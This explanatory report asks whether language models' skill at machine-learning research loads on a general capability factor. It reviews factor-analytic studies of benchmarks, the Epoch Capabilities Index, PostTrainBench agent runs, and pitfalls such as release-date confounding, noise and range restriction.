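# Does skill at machine-learning research follow from a language model's general capability?

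## What is being asked, and why does it matter?

Language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can now do some of the work of the people who build them, such as writing training code, running experiments and adjusting other models. How well a given model does this work is hard to tell from its place in a general ranking, which averages results over many different tests. In November 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, 67 points on one such ranking, its Intelligence Index (*Kimi K2-Thinking*, 2025). That put it above every other model that the public can download and behind only GPT-5 among the proprietary ones. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) then gave the same model ten hours at a time on one graphics processor to improve some small language models. Afterwards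 the small models averaged 7.2% on a set of tests, slightly below the 7.5% they averaged with no training.

The Kimi result is not enough to tell whether skill at AI research comes with general capability or is partly a separate skill. Rank and colleagues ran the model only once per task, inside OpenCode, an open-source program that carries out a model's commands on a computer. GPT-5.1 Codex Max, an OpenAI model, averaged 7.7% in OpenCode and 19.7% in OpenAI's own equivalent, so some of Kimi's failure may be due to the software. A later version, Kimi K3, also did far better in *TrainExplorer* (2026), where it raised one small model's score from 4.5% to 30.3%. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 30.8%, GPT-5.6 Sol 36.5% and Grok 4.5 only 19.9%. A low score can come from a missing skill, unsuitable software or bad luck, and it takes many models and several tests to tell which.

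### Models, benchmarks and agents

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights, and training a model means adjusting them. Developers do this in two stages. In the first, pre-training, they run the function over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights so that the text that actually came next gets a higher probability. The result is a base model, which continues text fluently, but when asked a question, it may ramble or answer in a form that nobody can mark. Qwen3-1.7B, a small base model, scored 8.5% when Rank and colleagues gave it a multiple-choice science test on which blind guessing would score 25%.

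Post-training, the second stage of training, turns the base model into an assistant. Developers either train the model to imitate good answers (supervised fine-tuning) or score its attempts and strengthen whatever led to high scores (reinforcement learning). Much of an assistant's ability to follow instructions and use tools comes from post-training, which is also the task Kimi K2 Thinking failed at.

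A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. GSM8K consists of grade-school arithmetic problems, and HumanEval asks for short Python functions that match a description. A general index combines several benchmarks into one number. The version of the Intelligence Index in Artificial Analysis' *Meta*, a late-2026 page on Meta's models, draws on nine evaluations, which range from physics problems and professional documents to software engineering and scientific work at a command line. Such an index already includes a good deal of coding, which tests of AI research also involve, so some agreement between the two is built in. A score also means little outside its own version of the index. Meta's model Muse Wonder scored 52 in October 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the frontier*, and 44 in the later table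 from Artificial Analysis.

On its own, a model only produces text. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, the software that lets it run code, use tools and work in a loop. The scaffold gives the model the state of the task, runs any command in its reply, adds the output to the record and prompts the model for the next step.

Rank and colleagues print one such run in condensed form. Claude Opus 4.5, running in the Claude Code scaffold, had to improve a Google base model's performance on HumanEval. It checked the clock and the processor, found that the base model solved none of 20 sample problems, searched the web for training data, and wrote a training program with a filter to keep HumanEval problems out of the data. The first attempt, on 203,178 examples, hit a time limit after almost six hours, when it was 38% done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and finished the training. The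 evaluation then crashed because a configuration file was missing, so the agent downloaded the file and measured a score of 28.7%. A last round with up to 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The whole run took nine hours and twenty minutes and cost $4.62 in Claude usage fees.

Every result of this sort measures a model and its scaffold together. The scaffold's effect varies by model. Opus 4.5 scored about the same in OpenCode (17.3%) as in Claude Code (17.1%), whereas the OpenAI model lost more than half its score when moved to OpenCode.

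### Four parts of AI research

Training a small model to do well on a known test is only part of what AI researchers do. The available tests cover four parts of their work.

Machine-learning (ML) engineering is building, debugging and tuning machine-learning systems to improve a given metric. For example, a bakery might want to predict next week's sales from three years of till receipts. Someone has to clean up the receipts, choose a type of model, find out why it sometimes predicts negative sales, and keep adjusting it until its error stops falling on weeks left out of its training data. The bakery chooses this metric in advance, and each attempt is scored on it.

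A research environment is an open-ended test task in which an agent runs machine-learning experiments under a time or compute budget. For example, the agent might have a weekend and one computer to fix a telephone system that keeps misunderstanding callers with a regional accent. More recordings might help, as might a different way of dividing up the sound or something nobody has tried yet, but each experiment leaves less time for others.

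Self-training means that a system improves itself or models of its own kind, by training weights or rewriting its scaffold. A bank's chat assistant does this if it writes thousands of practice conversations and then trains its next version on them. Opus 4.5's ten hours with the Google model also count in a looser sense, because one language model trained another, much smaller one.

Research judgement is choosing what to test, designing informative experiments and deciding what their results support. Suppose a bank puts a retrained assistant into service and complaints drop, but the bank also hired more telephone staff that month. A researcher with good judgement sees that the drop is not yet evidence that the retraining worked. Before recommending a second round of retraining, she randomly assigns customers to the old or the new assistant and compares the results.

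These parts overlap in practice. Opus 4.5 needed engineering to get past the missing file and some judgement to decide how much data to give up, and the 37.3% reflects both. Separating the parts is still useful, because general capability might account for nearly all the differences between models in one part and much less in another, which a single answer for "AI research" as a whole could hide.

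### What it means for a skill to load on a general factor

The general capability factor is the single statistical dimension that best accounts for why language models' scores on different benchmarks rise and fall together. School marks can be analysed the same way, with pupils in place of models and subjects in place of benchmarks. Across mathematics, physics, French, history and sport, pupils who do well in one subject, such as physics, tend to do well in another, such as history. A statistician can summarise this tendency by giving each pupil a single number, chosen to reproduce the correlations between subjects as closely as one number can. This number is the pupil's standing on a general factor.

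A subject's loading is how strongly its marks move with the factor across pupils. If the loading is near 1, the marks follow the factor almost exactly, and if it is near 0, they are almost unrelated to it. In the simplest case, with one factor and all marks on a common scale, the square of the loading is the share of the variation in a subject's marks that the factor accounts for. If physics loads at 0.9 and sport at 0.2, the factor accounts for 81% of the variation in physics marks and 4% in sport marks. The same relationship appears in results for language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites a study by Ilić and Gignac in which the benchmarks had an average loading of 0.81 on a general factor and the factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in results, which matches 0.81 squared.

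We can test whether research skill loads on the general factor by adding a column for it to the mark sheet and seeing how closely it follows the others. A loading below 1 would not by itself reveal a separate talent. The 19% of physics that the factor leaves over may partly reflect a gift for physics, but some of it comes from things like a badly worded question or a pupil being ill on the day. Leftovers that several subjects share are better evidence. If pupils who paint better than their general standing predicts also make better pots than it predicts, the general factor is missing something like artistic skill. Similarly, a separable factor for AI research would be a further dimension that several research benchmarks share and that the general factor does not account for.

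### Correlated, proportional, commonly caused

Saying that research skill follows general capability can mean that the two are correlated, that one rises in proportion to the other, or that they have the same cause. Each can be true when another is false.

The most modest claim is correlation, meaning that models with higher general scores tend to have higher research scores. A table with enough models can show whether they do. A loading measures this kind of correlation.

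A stronger claim is that research skill grows in proportion to general capability, by about a tenth when general capability grows by a tenth. Even a perfect correlation would not establish this. Five imaginary models could have general scores of 40, 45, 50, 55 and 60, and research scores of 10.0, 10.1, 10.2, 10.3 and 10.4. The correlation is exactly 1, but from the first model to the last the general score grows by 50% and the research score by only 4%. Research scores could also stay flat over a long stretch of general progress and then climb steeply. "A tenth more" makes sense only on a scale with a real zero and equal steps. Benchmark percentages hardly qualify, since a rise from 90% to 95% halves the errors, while a rise from 10% to 15% removes few of them. Hours of researchers' work saved would be a better unit, but such figures are harder to find.

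Finding a factor does not establish a common cause, because a factor only describes how pupils, or models, differ from one another, not what is inside them. Marks in mathematics and Latin may go together because quick learners pick up both, or because well-off parents pay for a tutor in each. The marks would look the same either way, but an intervention could help distinguish the explanations. If the tutors were responsible, dismissing the Latin tutor would lower marks in Latin but not in mathematics. In language models, the counterpart of quick learning would be an underlying ability that helps with both examinations and experiments, perhaps the ability to keep a long chain of reasoning free of errors. The counterpart of the two tutors would be a developer who trains each new model harder on both kinds of task. A weak correlation does not rule out a common cause either, since noisy research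 tests, or a comparison among models of similar ability, can hide a real connection.

### What depends on the answer

If research skill comes with general capability, a company that only wants to sell a better assistant will also get a better AI researcher, and would find it hard to hold back the research skill while improving the rest. General test scores would then give reasonable warning of how well models can do research. The link also lends support to the argument for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that are good at AI research build systems that are even better at it. If the skill is separable, it could lag behind general capability, and models that score well on general tests would still need people to direct their experiments. A model with a modest general ranking might also be a very good researcher, which the rankings would not show. Or developers could train the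 skill alone, and some have begun to try. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) reports that several groups have improved agents' results at post-training by adding structure to the way they work. One scaffold, AutoTrainess, sets out planning, data preparation, training and evaluation as explicit steps. RSI-Dojo itself provides post-training tasks that agents can execute in large numbers, in order to collect records of their attempts from which a model can learn the skill directly.

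## What is the general capability factor of language models, and how strong is it?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others, and he proposed that a single quantity, general intelligence, explained this. Statisticians call this pattern, in which every pair of tests correlates positively, a positive manifold. Researchers usually find it in language models too, but their estimates of how much of the variation in scores a single factor explains range from about half to more than nine tenths. The estimates differ partly because the studies use different methods and partly because they cover different models and tests.

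### One ability plus a remainder

The one-factor model splits every score into two parts:

score of model *i* on benchmark *j* = loading of *j* × ability of *i* + remainder

Scores here are in standard deviations from the average, so that results on easy and hard tests are comparable. Suppose a model's ability is 1.5 standard deviations above average and a coding benchmark has a loading of 0.8. The factor then predicts a coding score 1.2 above average (0.8 × 1.5). If the model scores 0.9 above average, the remainder is −0.3.

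Nobody observes the abilities or the loadings directly, so factor analysis infers the loadings from the correlations between benchmarks. If the remainders on different benchmarks are uncorrelated, the correlation between two benchmarks equals the product of their loadings. For example, if a science benchmark correlates at 0.72 with a coding benchmark and 0.63 with a history benchmark, and the coding and history benchmarks correlate at 0.56, then loadings of 0.9 for science, 0.8 for coding and 0.7 for history reproduce all three correlations exactly.

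Fitting one factor to three benchmarks proves little, because three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations. Ten benchmarks have 45 correlations but only ten loadings, so a single factor can fail to fit them. If two coding tests with loadings of 0.8 correlate at 0.85 instead of the predicted 0.64, they share something beyond the general factor, and the statistical model needs a second factor.

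The other common method, principal component analysis (PCA), finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. Researchers often treat this sum, called the first component, as the general factor. But *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* points out that PCA has no remainder term. It therefore counts the quirks of a single benchmark, such as an odd answer format, as part of what the benchmarks have in common. As a result, PCA usually gives a higher percentage than a factor analysis of the same scores. In the example of science, coding and history, the first principal component accounts for 76% of the variation, while the general factor from factor analysis accounts for 65% (the average of the squared loadings).

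PCA also finds a first component in pure noise. With four unrelated benchmarks, this component accounts for at least a quarter of the variation, and with only a few models it can account for much more by chance. To guard against this, researchers use parallel analysis, which repeats the calculation many times on shuffled or random scores that have no real relationship. They keep only the factors or components that are larger than chance would produce.

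### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins different benchmarks

Both methods work best when few scores are missing, but most combinations of model and benchmark have no score. Testers stop using a benchmark once new models score close to 100%, and they seldom test old models on new benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) handles the missing scores by estimating one overall score per model from whichever benchmarks it was tested on. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, now builds the index from 41 benchmarks.

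The method resembles a chess site that rates players and puzzles on the same scale. Epoch AI gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. An S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, turns these into an expected score:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with a capability of 140 scores 50%. Ten more points of capability would raise its score to 73%. A model at 170 scores 95%, and ten more points would add only about three percentage points, because the curve of score against capability flattens near the top. The curve also flattens near the bottom, so very weak models get nearly the same score even if their capabilities differ. A benchmark with a steeper slope goes from nearly impossible to nearly solved over a smaller range of capability. For multiple-choice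 tests, the curve has to start at the score expected from guessing rather than at zero.

With this curve, Epoch can compare models that have no test in common. Suppose an old model scores 30% on an easy benchmark and a new one scores 70% on a hard benchmark. A third model, released between them, scores 90% on the easy one and 20% on the hard one. If both benchmarks have a slope of 0.1, the scores on the easy one imply that the middle model is about 30 points above the old model, and the scores on the hard one imply that the new model is about 22 points above the middle one. The new model is therefore about 52 or 53 points ahead of the old one. In practice, Epoch estimates all capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. The first version covered around 200 models.

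The chained comparison works only if the middle model shows the same relative ability on both tests. If its developer had trained it especially hard for the easy benchmark, the estimated gap between the other two models would be wrong. Having more models tested on both benchmarks reduces such errors, but the method still assumes that one number can adequately describe a model, an assumption Epoch itself calls over-simplified.

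Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that a model's ECI predicts the benchmark scores used to calculate it very well. This fit is evidence for a single dimension of capability. The single number itself is not, because the ECI assumes one dimension and would give each model one number even if there were more. In a comparison by Epoch AI, the index had a median correlation of 0.90 with the benchmarks, although some agreement is inevitable because the index is calculated from them. The weakest correlation was 0.46, so at least one benchmark follows the index only loosely.

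### The first factor studies

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), the earliest factor analysis of language models, found no single dominant ability. It analysed the results of 29 models, including several versions of GPT-3, on 27 tasks. The tasks mostly correlated positively, at 0.56 on average, but three factors described them best, together accounting for 82% of the variation. The factors were comprehension, such as summarising BBC articles; reasoning, such as arithmetic problems; and language modelling in the narrow sense, predicting the next piece of text in samples of English.

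The three factors correlated with one another at between 0.22 and 0.51, so a general factor could still underlie them. The sample of 29 models is very small for an analysis of 27 tasks, and Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that the three-factor model fitted poorly by the usual standards.

Post-training may explain part of the split. Models tuned to follow instructions tended to be worse at language modelling (a correlation of −0.50) and better at reasoning (0.44), and the sample also included models without this tuning. Nearly every assistant is now instruction-tuned, so a split of this kind would probably be less visible among current models.

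Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, used a much larger sample, drawn from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They cut their first download of 3,862 models to 591 because many were slight variations on one another, which would have inflated the correlations. The correlations between their 12 tests were all positive and averaged 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. Both figures are well above those for people, in whom the average correlation between mental tests is about 0.45 to 0.50 and a general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation.

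Ilić and Gignac expected to find a general ability and four narrower ones: reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. The statistical model with those four abilities did not give a usable solution. A model with a general factor fitted acceptably once they added a smaller factor shared by the reading and knowledge tests. A group of questions on algebra, statistics and econometrics had the highest loading on the general factor, 0.96.

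Some of the factor's strength comes from the choice of tests. Nine of the 12 used questions from one multiple-choice exam, MMLU, and the three knowledge tests correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were practically one test. None of the 12 involved images or required more than a short answer. Ilić and Gignac accept that a broader set of tests might have given a weaker factor.

They call what they found "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it is intelligence or achievement. Intelligence, in their sense, is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, but a language model may have seen questions very similar to the test's during training. They mention IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. IBM had designed it for that game, and it would probably have done badly on a reasoning test. The distinction matters for AI research because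 a researcher is often looking for a result that nobody has written down yet. A factor that reflects how much knowledge a model has absorbed would be a weaker guide to that work than one that reflects how well it handles new problems.

### How strong the factor is among newer models

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analyzed scores from Artificial Analysis for 156 models on ten standard benchmarks. Parallel analysis indicated one factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, so the factor explains more than half of the variation in each. This is the clearest current evidence for a strong general factor, because the sample is fairly large and the method, unlike PCA, allows each benchmark to have some variation that the factor doesn't explain.

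Different benchmarks also rank models in broadly similar orders. Epoch AI calculated rank correlations, which depend only on the order in which two benchmarks place the models, so they are less affected by curved relationships between scores, such as those that arise when models score near the maximum on one benchmark. The median correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. Epoch also sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other. The median correlation for pairs within a category differed by only about 0.1 from the median for pairs from different categories.

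Some of these pairs have as few as five models in common, and differences in the models' ages inflate many of the correlations. METR's benchmark, which measures how long a task a model can complete, has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Models released that far apart will rank in the same order on almost any test, but two models from the same month might not, so some researchers remove the effect of release date before they look for a factor.

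In Epoch AI's PCA of the data behind the ECI, the first component captured only about half of the variation. The weights Epoch lists for it are all positive and range from 0.19 to 0.30, so no small group of benchmarks dominates. The second component was barely larger than chance would produce. Epoch included only benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, and filled in each missing score with an estimate from the five most similar models.

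Epoch's use of PCA is unlikely to explain why its figure is lower than the 75% found by Haznitrama and colleagues, because PCA tends to overstate how much the first component explains. A more likely reason is that Epoch's tests are more varied. They include computer games, design software, video and operating a desktop computer, as well as the usual science and mathematics questions. AI research is also unlike an exam, so Epoch's lower figure may be a better guide to how much a general factor would explain if tests of research were added.

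Language models are also an odd population to generalise from. Psychologists can try to draw a representative sample of people, but *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* notes that developers may release only the models that did well in internal tests, and that the whole population changes within a few years. A loading estimated on the models of 2024 could be wrong for those of 2026 even if it was calculated correctly.

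### Is the factor only model size?

Larger models do better at nearly everything, so the effect of size can look like a general ability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is largely a proxy for size. The thesis uses results for 4,395 publicly available models on 19 groups of questions from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. The tasks include recognising sarcasm and naming the shape that a piece of drawing code would produce.

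The thesis includes size as a separate variable in its statistical model, so the factor doesn't absorb the effect of size. The logarithm of the number of weights influences several capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. The dominant factor then disappears, and the model fits the data better than an ordinary factor model by measures that reward simplicity. The capabilities it estimates also predict scores on held-out tasks more accurately than those from an earlier method based on PCA.

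In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of weights accounted for about a quarter of the variation in general ability. Ability rose steeply up to about 10 billion weights and more slowly after that. The number of weights is an incomplete measure of scale, because models of the same size can be trained on different amounts of text. A measure that included the amount of training might account for a good deal more of the variation.

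The general factor can be useful for forecasting even if it is a stand-in for scale. The thesis describes work by Ruan and colleagues, who found that one component accounted for about 80% of the variation in seven benchmarks across 77 models. They could predict how stronger models would do on complex tasks outside the seven benchmarks by using the first three components and scores from weaker models only. But if the factor mostly reflects how much computing power and text went into a model, it could easily fail to capture a skill that depends on special training data, as AI research might.

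### Evidence for further dimensions

Krakauer (2026) argues in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that the general factor has begun to weaken as developers specialise. He grouped models by release date and ran a principal component analysis on each group's scores on four benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programs. The first component explained 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 80% among seven models from the next six months. It explained 64% among four models released after that, when developers had begun to train models to reason at length before answering.

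The last figure, 64%, comes from only four models and is compatible with a strong general factor or with none at all. Krakauer shuffled the scores of the eight models from the 92% period to see what chance would produce, and in one shuffle out of twenty the first component still accounted for 61% or more of the variance. Chance would produce even higher figures with four models. Krakauer accepts that the sample is too small to test.

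Krakauer has better evidence for a decline between the two periods before that. With graduate-level science questions added as a fifth benchmark and seven models in each period, the first component's share of the variation fell from 92% to 77%, though both figures are well above what chance would produce. But the average score had risen from 59% to 80%, which left the later models less room to differ. Correlations shrink when models are close together in ability (range restriction), so the factor could have weakened even if models had not become more specialised. When he pooled all the periods, the first component accounted for more than 90% of the variation on the four benchmarks throughout, and no second component passed the shuffling test in any of his analyses.

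After Krakauer removed the first component, seven of the ten remaining correlations between the five benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. He infers that models trade one skill for another, but most of the negative correlation comes from the arithmetic. The five benchmarks have almost equal weights in the first component, so once it is removed, each model's five leftovers must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is above expectation on one benchmark has to be below it on another. If the leftovers vary by similar amounts, their average correlation will be about −0.25 whatever the models are like.

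The pairs that stay positive are more informative. Scores in competition mathematics still correlated with scores in graduate-level science (0.59), and school arithmetic with short programming tasks (0.53). But the first correlation was unstable, falling from 0.92 to 0.13 between the two periods that had seven models each.

Visual puzzles may measure something that the general factor misses. Haznitrama and colleagues gave up to ten models a version of Raven's matrices, an intelligence test that involves completing patterns of shapes. Scores on the picture version barely correlated (0.09) with the models' average on standard benchmarks. They correlated strongly (0.87) with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract patterns, but only six models had results on both.

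An extension of the ECI from September 2026 replaces each model's single ability with four, covering abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, older question-and-answer tests and agentic work (long tasks done step by step). If the agentic ability is real, research tasks might depend on it more than on the others. The four abilities predict held-out scores better than a single number does. However, only 6% of the table of scores is filled, and the calculation produced different sets of abilities from run to run until two assumptions were added. The agentic ability is therefore partly a result of those assumptions, which are that experts do at least as well as ordinary people on every skill and that each new model in a family probably improves on the last.

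### Which sets of tests include AI research?

A study can estimate a loading only for the tests it contains, and most of these studies contain no task from machine-learning research.

| Study | Tests | Any AI research task? |
|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 27 tasks in comprehension, reasoning and text prediction | None |
| Ilić and Gignac | 12 tests, mostly exam questions in mathematics, history and other subjects | None |
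| *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* | 19 groups of logic, language and common-sense questions | None |
| Krakauer, main analyses | Four or five tests of knowledge, mathematics, science and short programs | None |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | Ten standard benchmarks | Unlikely |
| Epoch AI, PCA | Benchmarks since 2023, including games and computer use | At least one, WeirdML |

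Haznitrama and colleagues needed scores from more than 100 models on each benchmark, and few testers would pay to run that many models through a long research task. WeirdML is the only benchmark in Epoch's data that covers any AI research. It tests the engineering part by having models write code that trains small systems on unusual problems.

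## How could one test whether research skill loads on the factor?

The closest published figure to a loading for AI research is WeirdML's weight of 0.26 on the first component of Epoch AI's analysis. The weights of all the benchmarks range from 0.19 to 0.30, so WeirdML seems to follow the general trend about as closely as the others do. But a separate research factor would have to show up in several research benchmarks, so an analyst would need scores from the same models on a number of these and on a set of general benchmarks. Those scores would allow a structural test and a predictive test.

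### The structural test and the predictive test

In the structural test, the analyst removes the general factor's contribution from every benchmark score and looks for a shared pattern in what remains. The pattern counts as a research factor only if it is stronger than chance would produce and the research benchmarks load on it more heavily than on any other factor.

A stricter version of this test compares factor structures that the analyst specifies in advance. *AI Cartography* (2026) sets out rival models, including one in which each benchmark measures a separate, unrelated ability and one in which a single ability underlies them all. For AI research, the useful comparison would be between a model with only a general factor and one that also has a research factor.

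In the predictive test, the analyst holds out one research benchmark and predicts each model's score on it from the other benchmarks, once with a single general index and once with several factors. Suppose two models have the same average score, but one is strong on science exams and weak at long computer tasks, and the other is the reverse. A single index predicts the same research score for both. If the second model is better at research, a prediction from two factors can reflect that difference.

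A formula with more factors can always fit the scores it was built on at least as well as one with fewer, so the analyst has to compare the two on models that weren't used to build either. She averages the squared prediction errors for each method. ΔMSE is the average with the single index minus the average with several factors, so a positive number favours several factors.

### Zhu's study of economic benchmarks

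In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied both tests to paid work rather than research. Four benchmarks represented economic tasks: professional assignments (GDPval), command-line jobs (Terminal-Bench v2.1), and dealing with a simulated customer (τ²-Bench and τ³-Banking). Eight others covered science, general knowledge, coding, long documents and following instructions.

The scores came from Artificial Analysis, which runs every model in the same software. After removing models with too few scores, Zhu had 421 configurations, each of them one model at one setting of reasoning effort. Only 96 of them had scores on all twelve benchmarks, and both tests used those 96.

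In a three-factor solution, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance, the variation that benchmarks share. Release date explained about half of the differences between models on this factor. Zhu therefore adjusted for date by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores against release date and repeating the factor analysis on what the line did not explain. The method follows *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, which removed the effect of model size in a similar way.

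The adjustment cut the first factor's share by 14.9 points, to 59.6%. To see how certain this drop was, Zhu recalculated it on many random resamples of the models. The 95% interval ran from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7 points, so the data are compatible with no drop. When each model counted only once, whatever its settings, the drop was 24.1 points.

No economic factor appeared in the structural test. Parallel analysis kept a single factor both before and after the date adjustment. Before the adjustment, the first component accounted for 9.53 benchmarks' worth of variation out of twelve and the second for 0.91, while random scores would give a second component of up to 1.57. A second factor is hard to detect this way when the first component is so large, because the other eleven components shared only 2.47 benchmarks' worth of variation and the second would have needed almost two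 thirds of it.

Zhu then extracted three factors from the adjusted scores anyway, and all four economic benchmarks loaded mainly on the same one, with loadings between 0.50 and 1.01. (Loadings can exceed 1 when factors are correlated, as these were.) But even this factor is not specific to paid work, because a harder set of command-line tasks, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, loaded on it at 0.82, and a general-knowledge test loaded on it at 0.69.

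In the predictive test, three factors predicted the hidden economic scores slightly better than the average of the other benchmarks did, accounting for 81% of the variation rather than 77%. They reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (interval 0.019 to 0.055), with scores measured in standard deviations. They also reduced the error for the eight other benchmarks, by 0.048 on average. The gain therefore reflects some structure in the whole set of tests that a single average misses, and is not evidence of a special economic skill.

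The result depends on the prediction method. Zhu's figure comes from ridge regression, which predicts from a weighted sum of the factors and penalizes large weights. Two methods based on decision trees gave the opposite result, with a ΔMSE of −0.23 and −0.18. Zhu trusts the linear methods more because they predicted more accurately, and the tree methods may have overfitted, since 96 models is a small sample for them. But Zhu fixed only the hypotheses and thresholds in advance, not which method would decide the question.

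The choice of single index matters even more. Zhu used the plain average of the other benchmarks, which had a typical error of 0.474 standard deviations, compared with 0.433 for three factors. The first factor alone had a typical error of 0.950, so using it as the single index would have made three factors look far better than one number.

### What the same design would need for AI research

Nobody appears to have published this pair of tests for a set of AI-research benchmarks. Zhu's code is public and works on any table of scores with release dates, so the obstacle is assembling the table. It would need about a hundred models, each scored on perhaps four research benchmarks and a dozen general ones.

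Collecting the scores for this test would be expensive. In PaperBench, for example, agents reproduce published machine-learning papers from scratch. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) puts the cost of one full evaluation at about $832. Each of the 20 tasks can take up to 24 hours on one graphics processor. Testing a hundred models once each would therefore cost about $83,000 and take up to 48,000 processor-hours.

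The general index must also leave out the research benchmarks. Epoch AI now includes both PostTrainBench and WeirdML in the ECI, so scores on either would agree with that index partly because they are used to calculate it. For the same reason, the predictive test should hide all the research benchmarks at once. Zhu hid one economic benchmark at a time and left the other three among the predictors, so some of the gain may have come from those three.

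*PACE* (2026) explores whether selected questions from ordinary benchmarks can stand in for agentic benchmarks, on the reasoning that both draw on abilities such as planning, writing code and checking results. This is a cheaper version of the predictive test. If it worked for research benchmarks, it would save testers a great deal of money, but it would not show whether research skill is separate from general capability, because the selected questions might predict research scores through one ability or several.

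So far, direct comparisons between research scores and a general index tend to include very few models. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can investigate the inner workings of a language model, compares its overall scores with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for four models. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.80 and concludes that the two broadly align. But four of the 24 possible orders of four models would give a correlation of 0.80 or more, so unrelated rankings would do as well one time in six. On separate parts of the benchmark, the correlations for the same four models were 1.00, 0.40 and 0.40.

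### Removing the effect of release date

Differences in the models' ages can inflate the correlation between research and general scores. A partial correlation estimates how strong it would be among models of the same age:

partial correlation = (r<sub>RG</sub> − r<sub>RD</sub> × r<sub>GD</sub>) / √((1 − r<sub>RD</sub>²) × (1 − r<sub>GD</sub>²))

R stands for research scores, G for general scores and D for release date, and r<sub>RG</sub> is the ordinary correlation between research and general scores. If r<sub>RG</sub> is 0.85 and both kinds of score correlate with date at 0.8, date alone would produce a correlation of 0.64 (0.8 × 0.8) between them. The partial correlation would be (0.85 − 0.64) / 0.36, or 0.58. General scores would account for 72% of the variation in research scores across all models, but only 34% among models of the same age.

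With few models, even this figure would be very uncertain. A partial correlation of 0.58 has a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 0.7 with 96 models, but about 0.2 to 0.8 with 20 models, which is consistent with either a weak or a strong link.

As Zhu points out, later models come with better data, algorithms and post-training, so adjusting for release date removes real progress along with any coincidence of timing. A lower correlation after the adjustment is therefore not necessarily more accurate. If general capability makes newer models better at research, the adjustment removes part of the link being tested. The adjusted figure is the right one for choosing between two models released in the same month, but the unadjusted figure may be more useful for forecasting how good at research models will be in two years, provided that whatever has linked general capability and research skill so far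 continues.

### Noise and narrow samples

Research benchmarks are noisy, because each has few tasks and an agent's run can go wrong by accident. The reliability of a benchmark is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects real differences between models. Noise weakens a correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

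Suppose the true correlation between general capability and research skill is 0.9. If the research benchmark has a reliability of 0.6 and the general index has a reliability of 0.95, the observed correlation will be about 0.68 (0.9 × √0.57). Taken at face value, this would mean that general capability accounts for less than half of the variance in research skill, when it really accounts for 81%. Averaging three runs of the research benchmark would raise its reliability to about 0.82, if the random errors in each run are independent, and the observed correlation would rise to about 0.79.

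Adjusting for date makes noise a larger share of the variation in scores, because it removes some of the real differences between models but none of the noise. If the research benchmark with a reliability of 0.6 correlates with date at 0.6, date accounts for 36% of the variation in its scores. Noise makes up 40 of the remaining 64 percentage points, so the reliability falls to 0.38. Research skill could then look nearly unrelated to general capability among models of the same age simply because the benchmark no longer reliably distinguishes them.

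Comparing only models with similar general scores also shrinks the correlation, an effect called range restriction. Suppose research and general scores correlate at 0.85 across all models, and a tester picks a group whose general scores are half as spread out. If the relationship is a straight line with equal scatter throughout, the correlation within that group will be about 0.63. With a quarter of the spread, it will be about 0.37. This affects nearly every comparison of leading models, which are the ones testers most want to run on expensive research tasks. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, for example, the four models' general scores ranged only from 47 to 52.

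Range restriction may also help explain a result that seems to contradict the general factor. *APTBench* (2025) compared general benchmarks, such as exam questions and school mathematics, with agentic ones, such as repairing software. It found weak, mostly negative correlations and concluded that agentic tasks require distinct skills. But many recent models score near the top of those general benchmarks, so their scores differ little. This weakens any correlation, and in a small sample a weak correlation can be negative by chance. Testing a wider range of models would help show whether the skills are distinct.

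### Scaffolds, formats and shortcuts

Differences between scaffolds can hide a correlation or create one. *FML-bench* (2026) notes that research agents usually come with their own software, which makes it hard to tell what causes a difference in scores. Running every model in the same scaffold removes this difference but can disadvantage models that don't suit it, such as the OpenAI model that PostTrainBench ran in OpenCode. A better design would run each of several models in several scaffolds and estimate the effects of model and scaffold separately. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) takes this approach for coding agents and tests its predictions on a held-out benchmark.

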